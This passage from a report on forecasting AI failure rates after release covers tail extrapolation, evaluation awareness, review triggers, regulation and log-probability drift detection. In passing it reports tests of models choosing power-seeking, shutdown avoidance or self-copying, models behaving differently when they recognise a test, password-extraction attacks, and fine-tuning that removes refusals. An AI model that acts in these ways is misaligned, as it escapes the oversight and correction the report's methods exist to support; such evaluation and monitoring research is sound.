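To estimate a failure rate per conversation, a forecaster needs the average elicitation probability over all queries, including the many low ones, rather than the worst query's probability. Jones and colleagues come closer to this by forecasting the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold and the chance of at least one failure when each of n queries gets one reply. That chance can be high even if each query is unlikely to cause a failure. For example, it is 63% for 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance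 of causing one.

### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method on two kinds of behaviour. For misuse, they had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They measured how likely Anthropic's Claude models were to produce a specific harmful sentence, or a key word in it. For misaligned actions, they wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

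They based most forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against 10,000 to 90,000, so the longest extrapolation covered almost three orders of magnitude. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a bell curve to all the test scores rather than a line to the top ten. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Line through top ten | Bell curve |
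| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one failure | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: probability for the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned answers: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The line is more accurate than the bell curve throughout, but its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues also report that 72% of the worst-query forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses matter little in practice, since the probabilities were so small that the average absolute error stayed below 0.02. The direction of the errors is also fairly reassuring, because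 the line's forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

The most realistic test used sampled replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any reply that contained the key word. The extrapolation's average error for the worst query was 0.17, or a factor of 1.5. A no-change forecast, which carried forward the highest probability seen in the test, had an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. This is good evidence that extrapolation improves the forecast, though the checks extended only to 10,000 queries.

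Jones and colleagues' suggestion that forecasts for billions of queries would need "only slightly more extrapolation" on the plot seems optimistic. Going from 1,000 queries to 10 billion covers seven orders of magnitude, more than twice the distance they tested, and they report that the method's tendency to overestimate grew with the length of the forecast. They also varied only the number of queries, not their source.

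### Rare kinds of input

Real users' prompts do not all come from one source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the same method to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They used prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, they extrapolated only eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, and the forecast was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

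Their analysis of the error helps explain why the method overestimated in one study and underestimated in the other. Chance in the ranking of the top few scores tends to make the forecast too high. Curvature in the tail can raise or lower it. If the test lacks a rare kind of input, the forecast will be lower, because the line describes only the ordinary inputs. Jones and colleagues took most of their misuse queries for each substance from a single set of instructions, so the queries probably included few rare kinds.

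Schwarzer and Niekum also built a case in which this problem was severe. They told a model to keep a password secret, then tried to extract it with a set of prompts, 0.32% of which were specially optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. When they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled.

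If a model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common inputs can predict the rare scores. The zero-failure bound is more robust because it remains valid even when a random sample happens to miss a rare kind of input, but it is far too loose to be much use for rare failures.

### Cheaper estimates for single prompts

The extrapolation needs an elicitation probability for every test query, and estimating one by brute force may take thousands of replies. Angell and colleagues reduce that number with importance sampling. They shift the model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that produces harmful replies more often, sample from it, and weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model is to produce it relative to the unsafe version. If the unsafe version gives a certain reply once in 10 attempts and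 the original gives it once in 100,000, each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies.

They then used these estimates to forecast the worst case on unseen prompts and reported good agreement. However, this was an easy check. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests into a test set (30%) and a deployment set (70%), so most deployment prompts had other rewordings of the same request in the test set, and they were extrapolating to a set only a little more than twice as large.

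*PosteriorBench* reports less encouraging results for such shortcuts. It compared ways of generating realistic examples of a given behaviour, and found none that both used little compute and was faithful to the model's real behaviour. Xun and colleagues collected a billion replies from Qwen3.5-0.8B, 50 million to each of 20 real user prompts, so that they knew the true frequency of some simple behaviours, such as profanity or an unexpected Chinese character. They then tested the methods on 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour, with probabilities from about 1 in 10 to 1 in 100,000.

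When used to estimate how often the behaviour occurs, the best low-compute methods were wrong by a factor of roughly 20 to 90 on average, mostly because they underestimated. The most accurate method, which fine-tuned the model on real examples of the behaviour, required about four million model runs and was still off by a factor of about four. It would be better to count cases in four million ordinary replies, because even the rarest behaviour in the benchmark would appear about 40 times, enough to estimate its frequency to within about a third.

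Xun and colleagues also adapted the activation method of Angell and colleagues. It reliably increased some behaviours, such as profanity, but never raised others, such as mentions of goblins, to the 10% frequency the benchmark requires. A developer should therefore check the method against brute-force counts for the behaviour in question before using it.

The activation method also requires access to the model's weights. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that works without them and also identifies the regions of possible prompts where severe behaviour concentrates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) gives another way to estimate the probability of individual rare events, and suggests using the results in the forecast of Jones and colleagues. Better inputs would reduce one source of error but not supply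 the missing kinds of prompt.

### Representative, handwritten and adversarial prompts

A test gives a rate per conversation directly only if its prompts represent real use. Jones and colleagues suggest taking such prompts from earlier usage or a small trial release. These prompts are still somewhat out of date, because people ask for different things once a new model can do more. Testing with them is also inefficient, since nearly all of them are harmless.

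Handwritten prompts concentrate on the situations that worry the developer, so the share that fail depends on which prompts the writers include. To estimate the failure rate in use, the developer has to multiply the share that fail in each situation by how often that situation occurs. If 6 of 200 handwritten medical emergencies get a dangerous answer, and one conversation in 2,000 is a medical emergency, these cases add 15 failures per million conversations. An error in the one-in-2,000 figure changes this estimate by the same proportion.

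The chance of a harmful reply also depends on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without trying to defeat the safeguards, much as different users would phrase the same question. One request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, had about a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply from Phi-4, but the most effective of 25 rewordings had a 19% chance. Testing only one wording per situation can therefore give an estimate that is wrong by several orders of magnitude for that situation.

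Adversarial prompts come from a search for inputs that make the model fail. They can prove that a failure is possible even when a representative test finds no failures. But as Jones and colleagues point out, the search may find failures too rare to come up in practice, or miss ones that do. Forecasters therefore have to combine an attack's success rate with an estimate of how often people will use it. If an attack works 40% of the time and appears in one conversation in 100,000, it adds 4 failures per million conversations. If someone publishes it and its use grows a hundredfold, it adds 400 per million, even though the model hasn't changed.

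A sensible baseline would use representative prompts to estimate common failures, handwritten prompts for known dangerous situations, weighted by how often those situations occur, and a separate estimate for attacks. Adding the raw failure counts from all three would produce a number with no clear meaning.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves. Any such change biases the baseline, and running more tests does not remove the bias. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests, never misbehaves in those, and never mistakes real use for a test. If it misbehaves in 50 of every 100,000 real conversations, it will misbehave in about 10 of every 100,000 tests. If 10,000 tests find no misbehaviour, only the 2,000 that the model did not recognise are evidence about real use, so the upper bound on the rate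 of misbehaviour is 1,500 per million conversations instead of 300.

The bias could also go the other way, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction might do something it would not do if it expected real consequences. So a developer who knows only that a model often recognises tests can't simply multiply the measured rate by a correction factor.

The accuracy of the baseline depends on how much the model's behavior differs between testing and use. Representative prompts should produce the smallest difference, provided the rest of the test setting is realistic. A real request may still look like a test if the account has no history or the tools return obviously fake results. Deployment simulation, in which a new model responds to real past conversations, should remove some of these clues.

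Handwritten test prompts probably differ most from what users write, because they tend to be tidy, with one clear dilemma and all the relevant facts in place. For example, one of the questions about misaligned actions that Jones and colleagues used asks whether the model would resist a temporary shutdown or accept it, and offers the two answers as A and B. Few users would write that. The researchers warn that multiple-choice answers may not reflect behaviour on open-ended requests, so the small errors in their table are much weaker evidence about forecasting what an assistant would do than about forecasting its answers to such questions.

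Adversarial test prompts are often easy to recognise as hostile, but this need not bias the test result, because a real attacker's prompt is just as recognisable if it uses the same strange string of characters. Bias appears when the context of the test differs from that of a real attack, for instance when a simulated company network contains signs that no real company is involved.

If recognising a test lowers a model's highest elicitation probabilities, the fitted line starts too low, and extrapolation carries that bias into the forecast. The line can still fit the test data closely, so a good fit does not rule out the error. Developers can check for this by running the same task with and without the features suspected of revealing that it is a test, then comparing the rates.

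### Allowing for better prompts and tools

A baseline for misuse should also cover what people will learn to do with the model during the forecast period. Even if the developer doesn't change the weights, users will find better prompts and connect better tools, and some may fine-tune the model. Developers can allow for this by testing under more favourable conditions than users have at release, or by adding a margin to the measured capability.

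*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three cybersecurity tests. One of them, HonestCyberEval, gives the model favourable conditions by showing it the specific pieces of code that contain planted flaws. A real attacker would get no such help, so success is only weak evidence of danger. Failure is more informative, because a model that can't exploit a flaw it has been shown is unlikely to find and exploit one alone. Such a failure should also stay informative for longer as tools improve.

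For models that users can fine-tune, the allowance should include the loss of refusals. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on only ten examples, so a test of the intact model measures how well it refuses and may reveal little about what it could do for a determined user. The allowance should also cover repeated attempts, because a request with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

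The size of a margin is harder to justify. One source of evidence is how much an older model improved after release while its weights stayed the same. Suppose the model solved 20% of a set of dangerous tasks at release and 30% a year later, with better tools. A developer whose new model also solves 20% could then compare 30%, not 20%, with the level it considers unacceptable. This assumes that the new model has as much room to improve as the older one did, but it may have more or less.

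The forecast should list the margin separately from the baseline. If the two are combined, a later reviewer who notices that users have found better prompts may raise the estimate for a change the margin already covers.

### What can be kept after an update

Under the rule in *When benchmark inferences do not compose*, a developer re-examines only the evidence that an update affects. The baseline evidence to re-examine depends on whether the update changes the model, the rest of the system or how the system is used.

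| Change | Usually still valid | Needs new measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained or replaced weights | Definitions of failure; mix and number of conversations, if use stays the same | Failure rates; fitted tail; success of attacks; recognition of tests |
| New system prompt or filter | Definitions of failure; mix of conversations; tests of the bare model | Failure rates of the complete system |
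| New tool | Results for conversations that can't involve the tool | Rates and severity wherever the model can use it |
| Different users | Failure rates in situations already tested | Mix of conversations; rates in new situations |
| More use of the same kind | Failure rate per conversation | Number of conversations; rare failures that now matter |

Keeping a separate failure rate for each situation makes the last two changes much easier to handle. In the earlier example, a model answers 2 in 1,000 medical questions dangerously. If medical questions rise from 1% to 5% of conversations on a coding site, the operator can expect dangerous medical answers to rise from 2 to 10 per 100,000 conversations. The operator needs no new tests, as long as the new medical questions resemble the old ones. With only the overall rate on record, the operator would have to run new tests to estimate it again.

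A developer should be least willing to carry the fitted tail over to new weights. In a version of the password experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned a small model for 200 steps to make its worst failures easier to forecast while changing it as little as possible. Its predictions on ordinary prompts barely moved, but the highest probability of leaking the password fell by a factor of about 400 on average. Most updates don't target the tail as this training did. Still, a new version that behaves almost identically in everyday conversation may have a very different rate of rare failures, and that rate could rise instead of fall.

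## Reviewing the factors that can change, and deciding when to review them again

A developer who keeps a separate failure rate for each situation still has to notice when one goes out of date. In a structured review, the developer checks every factor on a fixed list, so the forecast doesn't depend on which changes someone happened to remember.

### How a structured review works

Each factor has written rules that tie a rating to evidence. For the shop's customer assistant in the earlier invented example, the rating for tool access might be 0 if the assistant can only read order records, 1 if it can draft a refund for staff to approve, and 2 if it can pay the refund itself. Two people rate every factor without seeing each other's answers and write down their evidence. They then resolve any disagreements, and a formula or an overall judgement turns the ratings into a new estimate.

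The written reasons matter most at the next review. If the reviewers in March wrote "1, because staff approve every refund", the reviewers in June can check whether staff still do. With only a "1", they have to start again and may mistake a change in their own opinion for a change in the system.

Because the forecast covers a future period, reviewers should rate each factor as it is now and as they expect it to be later. If the shop plans to add the refund tool next month, they would rate tool access 0 today and 2 for the rest of the quarter.

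### Which factors belong on the list

*Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) is a long questionnaire for AI projects, proposed to the Council of Europe. It defines a risk factor as a characteristic of a project's setting that precedes harm and is associated with a higher chance of it, without necessarily causing it. The project team has little control over circumstantial factors, which come from the legal, economic, political or technical surroundings. It has more control over modifiable factors, which come from how people build and use the system.

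This division is based on control, but a forecaster mainly cares whether a factor will change. Circumstantial factors can change too, for example when a court reinterprets a law or criminals get better tools, so the review should cover both kinds.

The questionnaire has 71 questions. Twenty are about the system's use, twenty are about its data, and the rest cover the project's goals, the model, its outputs, the people who operate it, and the rights it may affect. A worrying answer falls into one of three classes. A prohibitive factor calls for action to prevent the harm before the project goes ahead, a major factor indicates a significant risk that safeguards could make tolerable, and a moderate factor indicates one that safeguards could make broadly acceptable. For example, operating in a sector where the system may significantly affect vulnerable groups is a major circumstantial factor,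 and the team must then look closely at discrimination.

Leslie and colleagues deliberately avoided technical details so that their questions would suit any kind of algorithm. As a result, none of the questionnaire's headings covers system prompts, filters or routing. Abraham and Bucknall's list of system-layer components fills much of this gap. Besides those described earlier, it includes the tokenizer, which splits text into the units a model processes.

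*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) proposes scoring AI agents' individual actions instead of whole systems. It takes common dimensions of risk, such as accountability, privacy and human oversight, from a comparison of 11 governance frameworks, and users can add others for a particular field or action. In its example, an agent that opens accounts and fills in forms on websites is scored on consent, autonomy, privacy, cascading impact and reversibility (whether someone can undo the action).

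Listing factors separately can hide how they combine. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, criticise the EU's AI Act for sorting systems mainly by technology and area of application, which treats risk as largely fixed in advance. They borrow a method from climate science that builds realistic scenarios from four determinants: hazard (what could do harm), exposure (who or what it could reach), vulnerability (how badly it would affect them) and response (what people do about it). Each determinant has its own drivers, and the size of the risk depends on how they interact. A chatbot that starts giving slightly worse medical advice might do little extra harm if nurses check its answers, but much more if the hospital stops those checks in the same month.

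*Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) suggests building such scenarios in layers. An assessor might start with AI in law enforcement, then consider facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence separately. The paper is conceptual and leaves a formal model to future work.

The four determinants are a convenient way to arrange the factors from the other instruments.

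| Determinant | Factors to review | Taken from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | Prompts, retrieval, routing and tools; whether the system learns during use; whether people can undo its actions | Abraham and Bucknall; Leslie and colleagues; Satta Chiris and Mishra |
| Exposure | Number of people affected; breadth and length of deployment; uses outside the intended scope | Leslie and colleagues |
| Vulnerability | Vulnerable groups among the people affected; sensitivity of the data | Leslie and colleagues; Satta Chiris and Mishra |
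| Response | Filters; human checks and the time available for them; confirmation before an action; law in the sector | Abraham and Bucknall; Leslie and colleagues; Satta Chiris and Mishra |

Some factors could go in more than one row. A filter, for example, is part of the system that creates the hazard and also a response to that hazard. Reviewers should enter it only once, or they will count a single change to the filter twice in the estimate.

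### Points, multipliers and judgement

The simplest way to combine ratings is to add them up. Leslie and colleagues do this for each possible harm:

risk index = gravity + people affected + likelihood

Gravity is scored from 1 (minor or moderate) to 4 (catastrophic) and likelihood from 1 (unlikely) to 4 (very likely). The score for people affected is 0.5 for up to 10,000 people and rises by 0.5 with each tenfold increase, to a maximum of 2 for more than a million. An index of 5 or less is low risk, 5.5 to 6 moderate, 6.5 to 7.5 high, and 8 or more very high. In the sample report, the possible loss of life or of physical or mental integrity scores 4 for gravity, 1 for people affected and 2 for likelihood, which add up to an index of 7. If an update changed the likelihood from "possible" to "likely", the index would rise to 8, which is very high risk.

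Adding scores makes sense if each step on a scale stands for a multiplication, because adding logarithms multiplies the original numbers. But the weights then involve strong assumptions, such as that a hundredfold increase in people affected counts as much as a move from "possible" to "likely" in this index. The score also stops rising beyond a million people, so a chatbot that grew from 2 million to 200 million users would keep the same index, although it would harm about a hundred times as many people if the rate of harm stayed the same.

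A formula's clearest advantage is that anyone can check it. For example, Leslie and colleagues describe a serious harm that is likely and affects up to 10,000 people as high risk, but its score is 2 + 0.5 + 3 = 5.5, which is moderate by their own cut-offs. An error like this would be much harder to find in an unexplained judgement.

The index's formula also uses only one of the questionnaire's answers about risk factors, the number of people affected. A change in any other risk factor moves the index only if the team also changes its estimate of likelihood. Leslie and colleagues considered adding up the risk factors instead and left that option open. They described this part of their proposal as "unexplored territory".

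AURA uses a weighted average. Every dimension d gets a score s between 0 and 1 in each relevant context c, and the total is

γ = 100 × Σ_d u_d [Σ_c p(c|d) · s(c,d)] / Σ_d u_d

Here u_d is the importance of dimension d, and p(c|d) is the weight of context c within it. In the sample bands, the agent may proceed without asking if the score is below 30, needs some safeguard if the score is between 30 and 60, and must refer the action to a person if the score is above 60. The web agent scores 58, so it asks the user to confirm an email address and verifies the user's identity before it submits the form.

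An average can hide one very bad rating among many good ones. Suppose an action has ten equally weighted dimensions, each scored 0.2, for a total of 20. A new payment tool then makes the action nearly impossible to undo, raising the reversibility score to 0.9. The total rises only to 27, which still qualifies for automatic approval under AURA's sample bands. AURA also measures how unevenly the risk is spread, and this measure would rise from 0 to 42 out of 100. Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend a targeted review in such cases, but a user who applied only the sample bands would miss the problem.

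A multiplier adjusts the baseline rate. If the shop expects 20 wrongful refund promises per 100,000 conversations and thinks a new prompt will raise the rate by half, it multiplies 20 by 1.5 and gets a new estimate of 30. The shop can later check that estimate against what happened, which it can't do with an index of 7 or a score of 58 unless someone has worked out what rate of harm usually goes with them.

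Multipliers need good evidence because their errors compound. Four factors that each multiply the rate by 1.5 raise it about fivefold, but if the true figure for each is 1.2, the rate only about doubles. Reviewers can also count the same effect twice when factors overlap. For example, a supplier's new model may change how the assistant follows its prompt, and reviewers may apply one multiplier for the model and another for the prompt.

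A multiplier also fails when the baseline is zero. Betley and colleagues saw GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers rise from zero to 20%, which no multiplier could have predicted. When a change creates a new kind of failure, the forecaster has to add a separate rate for it.

In structured professional judgement, the assessor rates the same fixed list by written rules but then makes an overall judgement without a fixed formula, which leaves room for combinations of factors that no one anticipated. For example, an assessor may see that longer conversations matter little for a recipe assistant but a great deal for a companion app. However, two assessors can agree on every rating and still reach different conclusions, and a conclusion such as "moderate concern" is too vague to score afterwards. Asking assessors for a rate and a range solves the problem of vagueness.

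For a deployed system, a mixture of methods makes most sense. Reviewers can multiply the baseline by the effect of a change where someone has measured it, update the number of conversations where use has grown, and add a separate rate for each new kind of failure. They can use judgement for the remaining factors, as long as they record how far it moved the estimate and why. If the forecast turns out to be wrong, they can then see which step caused the error.

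### How far raters agree

A review can track change only if different people give similar ratings to the same evidence. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) tested this with two assessors, who rated security controls from 0 to 3. Of 30 ratings, 18 were the same, 11 differed by one level and one differed by more. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised larger differences.

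The assessors disagreed mostly when documents described a control but nothing showed that the system enforced it. For instance, a manual might require a vulnerability scan while the release process allowed new code through without one. A written rule could remove much of this ambiguity by allowing the higher rating only when there is evidence of enforcement.

A one-level difference matters more when a formula adds up the ratings. With ten factors and the same rate of disagreement, two assessors would differ on about four of them. If one assessor was consistently stricter, their totals would differ by about four points. A four-point rise between reviews by different assessors could therefore come entirely from the change of assessor.

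*Beyond the Mandate* (2026) found much closer agreement in a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. After practising on two examples, eight people rated threats on 11 standard security measures and 10 factors specific to agents. A formula then assigned each threat to a severity band, which matched the first rater's band in 111 of 120 cases. This figure isn't corrected for chance, and people can disagree about individual factors but still reach the same broad band.

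Agreement also depends on who gathers the evidence. *AgentStripes* (2026), which rates the maturity of AI agents, compared pairs of assessments that used different evidence files and different panels of judges. The panels' entries differed in 219 of 871 cases (25%). When different panels used the same evidence file, their entries differed in 13% of cases, though this figure comes from a smaller set of repeats. In more than half of the 219 differences, one panel gave a rating and the other left the item unassessed. A review therefore needs rules for finding and rating evidence, and for handling missing evidence.

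Some experts are also consistently stricter than others. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated a chatbot's replies about mental health. One expert gave 332 of 360 replies a 2 for keeping appropriate boundaries, including 163 of the 170 replies that another expert rated 4. If the more lenient expert had reviewed a system in March and the stricter one in June, the system would have seemed to deteriorate sharply even if it hadn't changed. The same people should do both reviews, or new reviewers should first rate the old evidence.

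These experts also tended to rely on an overall impression of risk instead of distinguishing between factors. If reviewers of whole systems do the same, a points formula will count one impression several times. (The study concerned single replies, so this may not carry over.)

Even if two raters agreed perfectly, their ratings could be wrong, because they could share a mistaken idea of what makes a system dangerous. Nobody appears to have compared ratings from AURA or the Council of Europe proposal with the harm that later occurred. The closest evidence comes from assessments of people who may reoffend, where structured judgement has a long record.

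### When to start a new review

The simplest approach is to review at fixed intervals. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Anthropic received full marks for stating how often it would evaluate its models, because it set both a time interval and an amount of additional computation between evaluations. Naver promised an evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. Microsoft promised one at least every six months, to account for better fine-tuning and tools. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on this criterion, meaning they said little or nothing about a schedule.

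Reviewing at fixed intervals catches slow changes that no single event would reveal, but it can catch sudden ones late. If a company reviews a system every six months and a harmful change is equally likely on any day, the change will go unreviewed for three months on average. The GPT-5 chat model that Kirgis and colleagues studied went from mostly bad to mostly good behaviour in about seven weeks.

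Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers based on events, each with its own consequence:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Updated documentation |
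| Component | A change to a prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, computation budget or tokenizer | A logged disclosure by a deadline |

They describe their proposed numerical thresholds as illustrative. They warn that providers could optimise for the test prompts while behaviour drifted on other prompts, and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones.

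The component trigger is the easiest to use, because a provider knows when it has changed a prompt. The capability and drift triggers depend on test results, so they can't be used on their own to decide when to test. Disclosing a component change would not by itself update the risk estimate, so for forecasting it would make sense for the change to also start a short review of the factors, which would be used to choose which tests to repeat.

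None of the triggers reliably detects a change in how people use the system. If teenagers adopt a chatbot that its developer tested with office workers, its components and its answers to a fixed set of prompts stay the same. The review needs a separate trigger for changes in who the users are, what they ask and how long they talk.

A review prompted by one change should also cover factors that have not changed, such as the internet access in AISI's cyber tests, because the change can make them more dangerous.

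Stored scores can hide such a shift. To save time, AURA keeps the score of each action and reuses it when an identical action comes up. If an update changes the model but not the description of the action or its context, AURA still uses the old score. Users could prevent this by recording the model version as part of the context. They would have to do the same for the language model that AURA uses as a rater, because an update to the rater could change an agent's scores even if the agent had not changed.

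A business that builds on another company's model can also test each update before adopting it, provided it can stay on a fixed version in the meantime. Abraham and Bucknall found this option in the documentation of five of nine providers. The business runs the old and new versions on the same conversations, with its own prompt, filters and tools in place, and compares the failures.

Ordinary conversations are a weak test for rare failures. At the shop's baseline of 20 wrongful promises per 100,000 conversations, a sample of 2,000 would contain 0.4 on average, or 0.8 if the update had doubled the rate, a difference too small to detect. Testing both versions on 400 handwritten refund disputes would be more useful. If the old version failed in 20 and the new one in 40, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The shop could then provisionally double its estimate for refund disputes,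 provided the handwritten ones resemble real ones. A brief check after the switch would still be worthwhile, because the shop cannot confirm, even with a dated version name, that the provider's filters and instructions are unchanged.

### Legal rules on modified systems

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has its own review trigger for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in recruitment or critical infrastructure. The trigger is a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose.

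Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning during use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Article 25 makes another company responsible as the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

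According to Ferrigno and colleagues, deployers (the organisations that use these systems) must also monitor the system, inform the provider of risks and suspend use if necessary. Public bodies and some private deployers must also assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use. Article 27 requires them to update that assessment if they consider that any of its elements has changed. Once these duties apply, the update will be one of the few legal requirements that a change in use can trigger, even if nobody has altered the system.

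General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission said that a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The company's duties as a provider of general-purpose models then cover only the modification. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this threshold mainly concerns fine-tuning and misses many changes to the rest of a deployed system.

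The threshold is also a poor guide to risk. Qi and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten examples, which took far less than a third of the original computation. The rule may be a reasonable way to decide who has to keep documentation, but a forecaster can't assume that a modification below the threshold is harmless.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise planned changes to a medical device in advance. To request this, the manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, first issued in December 2024, the plan should describe the planned modifications, set out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission,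 as long as it follows the protocol.

For example, the manufacturer of software that reads X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would state which data the manufacturer will use and how accurate the retrained version must be before release. This resembles a two-stage forecast, since the manufacturer names a factor that will change and decides beforehand how to measure the effect. But the plan covers only changes the manufacturer intends to make, so if hospitals start using the software on a different group of patients, someone has to notice by other means.

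### Whether newly discovered risks change companies' risk models

A review based on a fixed list can miss a risk that isn't on it, so people who discover a new risk after release need a way to add it. Stelling and colleagues examined whether the 12 companies' safety frameworks provide one.

Ten of the 12 companies scored between 0% and 10% on incorporating newly found risks into their risk models. Meta scored highest, at 75%. It allowed for entirely new areas of risk and committed to designing new tests for threats identified through its work with experts. However, its process started only when a model could carry out a whole threat scenario, so a model that made most of the steps easier might not have triggered it.

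Companies also did little to look for such risks. Nine of the 12 scored 10% or less on having an internal process to identify new areas of risk after deployment. Meta and Cohere led with 50%, and Meta did not say how often it would hold its workshops. Ten of the 12 also scored 10% or less on monitoring changes outside the model, such as attackers' abilities or the falling cost of getting dangerous help from a model. In Leslie and colleagues' terms, these are changes in circumstantial factors.

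The scores measure companies' written commitments, which may differ from what they do. A company may update its risk models without having promised to, or fail to update them after promising. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. The scores also involve judgement. One researcher first assessed each criterion, and two others reviewed the assessment until few disagreements remained. This improves consistency but does not measure how far independent raters would have agreed.

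Some of the results are already out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic replaced it with version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. The scores are evidence of how companies' frameworks treated new risks in 2025, but they should be checked before being applied to later versions.

Version 2.2 did contain a commitment that would suit a two-stage forecast. For models that needed its stricter safeguards, Anthropic had to specify in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted range of risk, and to set up regular reviews of its performance. Stating the evidence beforehand makes a bad result harder to explain away. If the commitment used a predicted rate instead of an accepted range, reviewers could also score the forecast at each review.

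## Detecting and measuring change after release

Reviewers can revise or score a forecast only if they measure what the system does after release. A measurement can show that the system has changed, that its behaviour has changed, or that harm has become more likely, and evidence for one of these may be weak evidence for the others. A supplier might move a model to different chips, which alters its calculations slightly without users noticing. A new version might write longer answers that do no more harm than the old ones. Harm can also become more likely while the system stays the same, for instance because more users ask medical questions.

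| Question | Method | What the method needs | What a positive result leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has anything changed? | Compare the probabilities the model gives to its next word | An interface that reveals them | What changed, and whether users would notice |
| Has behaviour changed? | Put the same questions to the old and new versions | The old version or its stored answers | How often such situations arise in real use |
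| Has harm become more likely? | Score a random sample of real conversations | The conversations, and people to check some of them | Whether the system or its users caused the rise |

### Whether anything has changed

Comparing the wording of a model's answers is a poor way to detect an update, because wording often varies without one and would constantly trigger false alarms. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts to two models 20 or 30 times each. At temperature zero, a setting that should make a model choose the most likely word every time, the number of distinct answers was 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o-mini (about seven in 30) and 9% for Llama-3.1-8B (about three in 30). At a temperature of 0.7, nearly every run produced new wording. The study was small and compared only words, so many of these answers may have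 meant the same thing.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, use the probabilities behind the words. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Some providers' interfaces return the logarithms of the highest 5 to 20 of these. The method has four steps:

1. Send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log-probabilities. Repeat until there are ten samples.
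2. Collect ten more samples later in the same way.
3. For each token i, average the log-probabilities in each group. The test score is the average absolute difference over all n tokens, S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ(before) − āᵢ(after)|.
4. Shuffle the 20 samples into two random groups of ten, recompute S, and repeat many times. If the real S is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, chance is an unlikely explanation.

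The shuffling is necessary because log-probabilities fluctuate even between identical requests. The provider processes each request in a batch with other people's and may send successive requests to different chips, and both slightly affect the arithmetic. One token is usually enough because fine-tuning or quantization tends to alter all the weights, which shifts the probabilities for almost any prompt.

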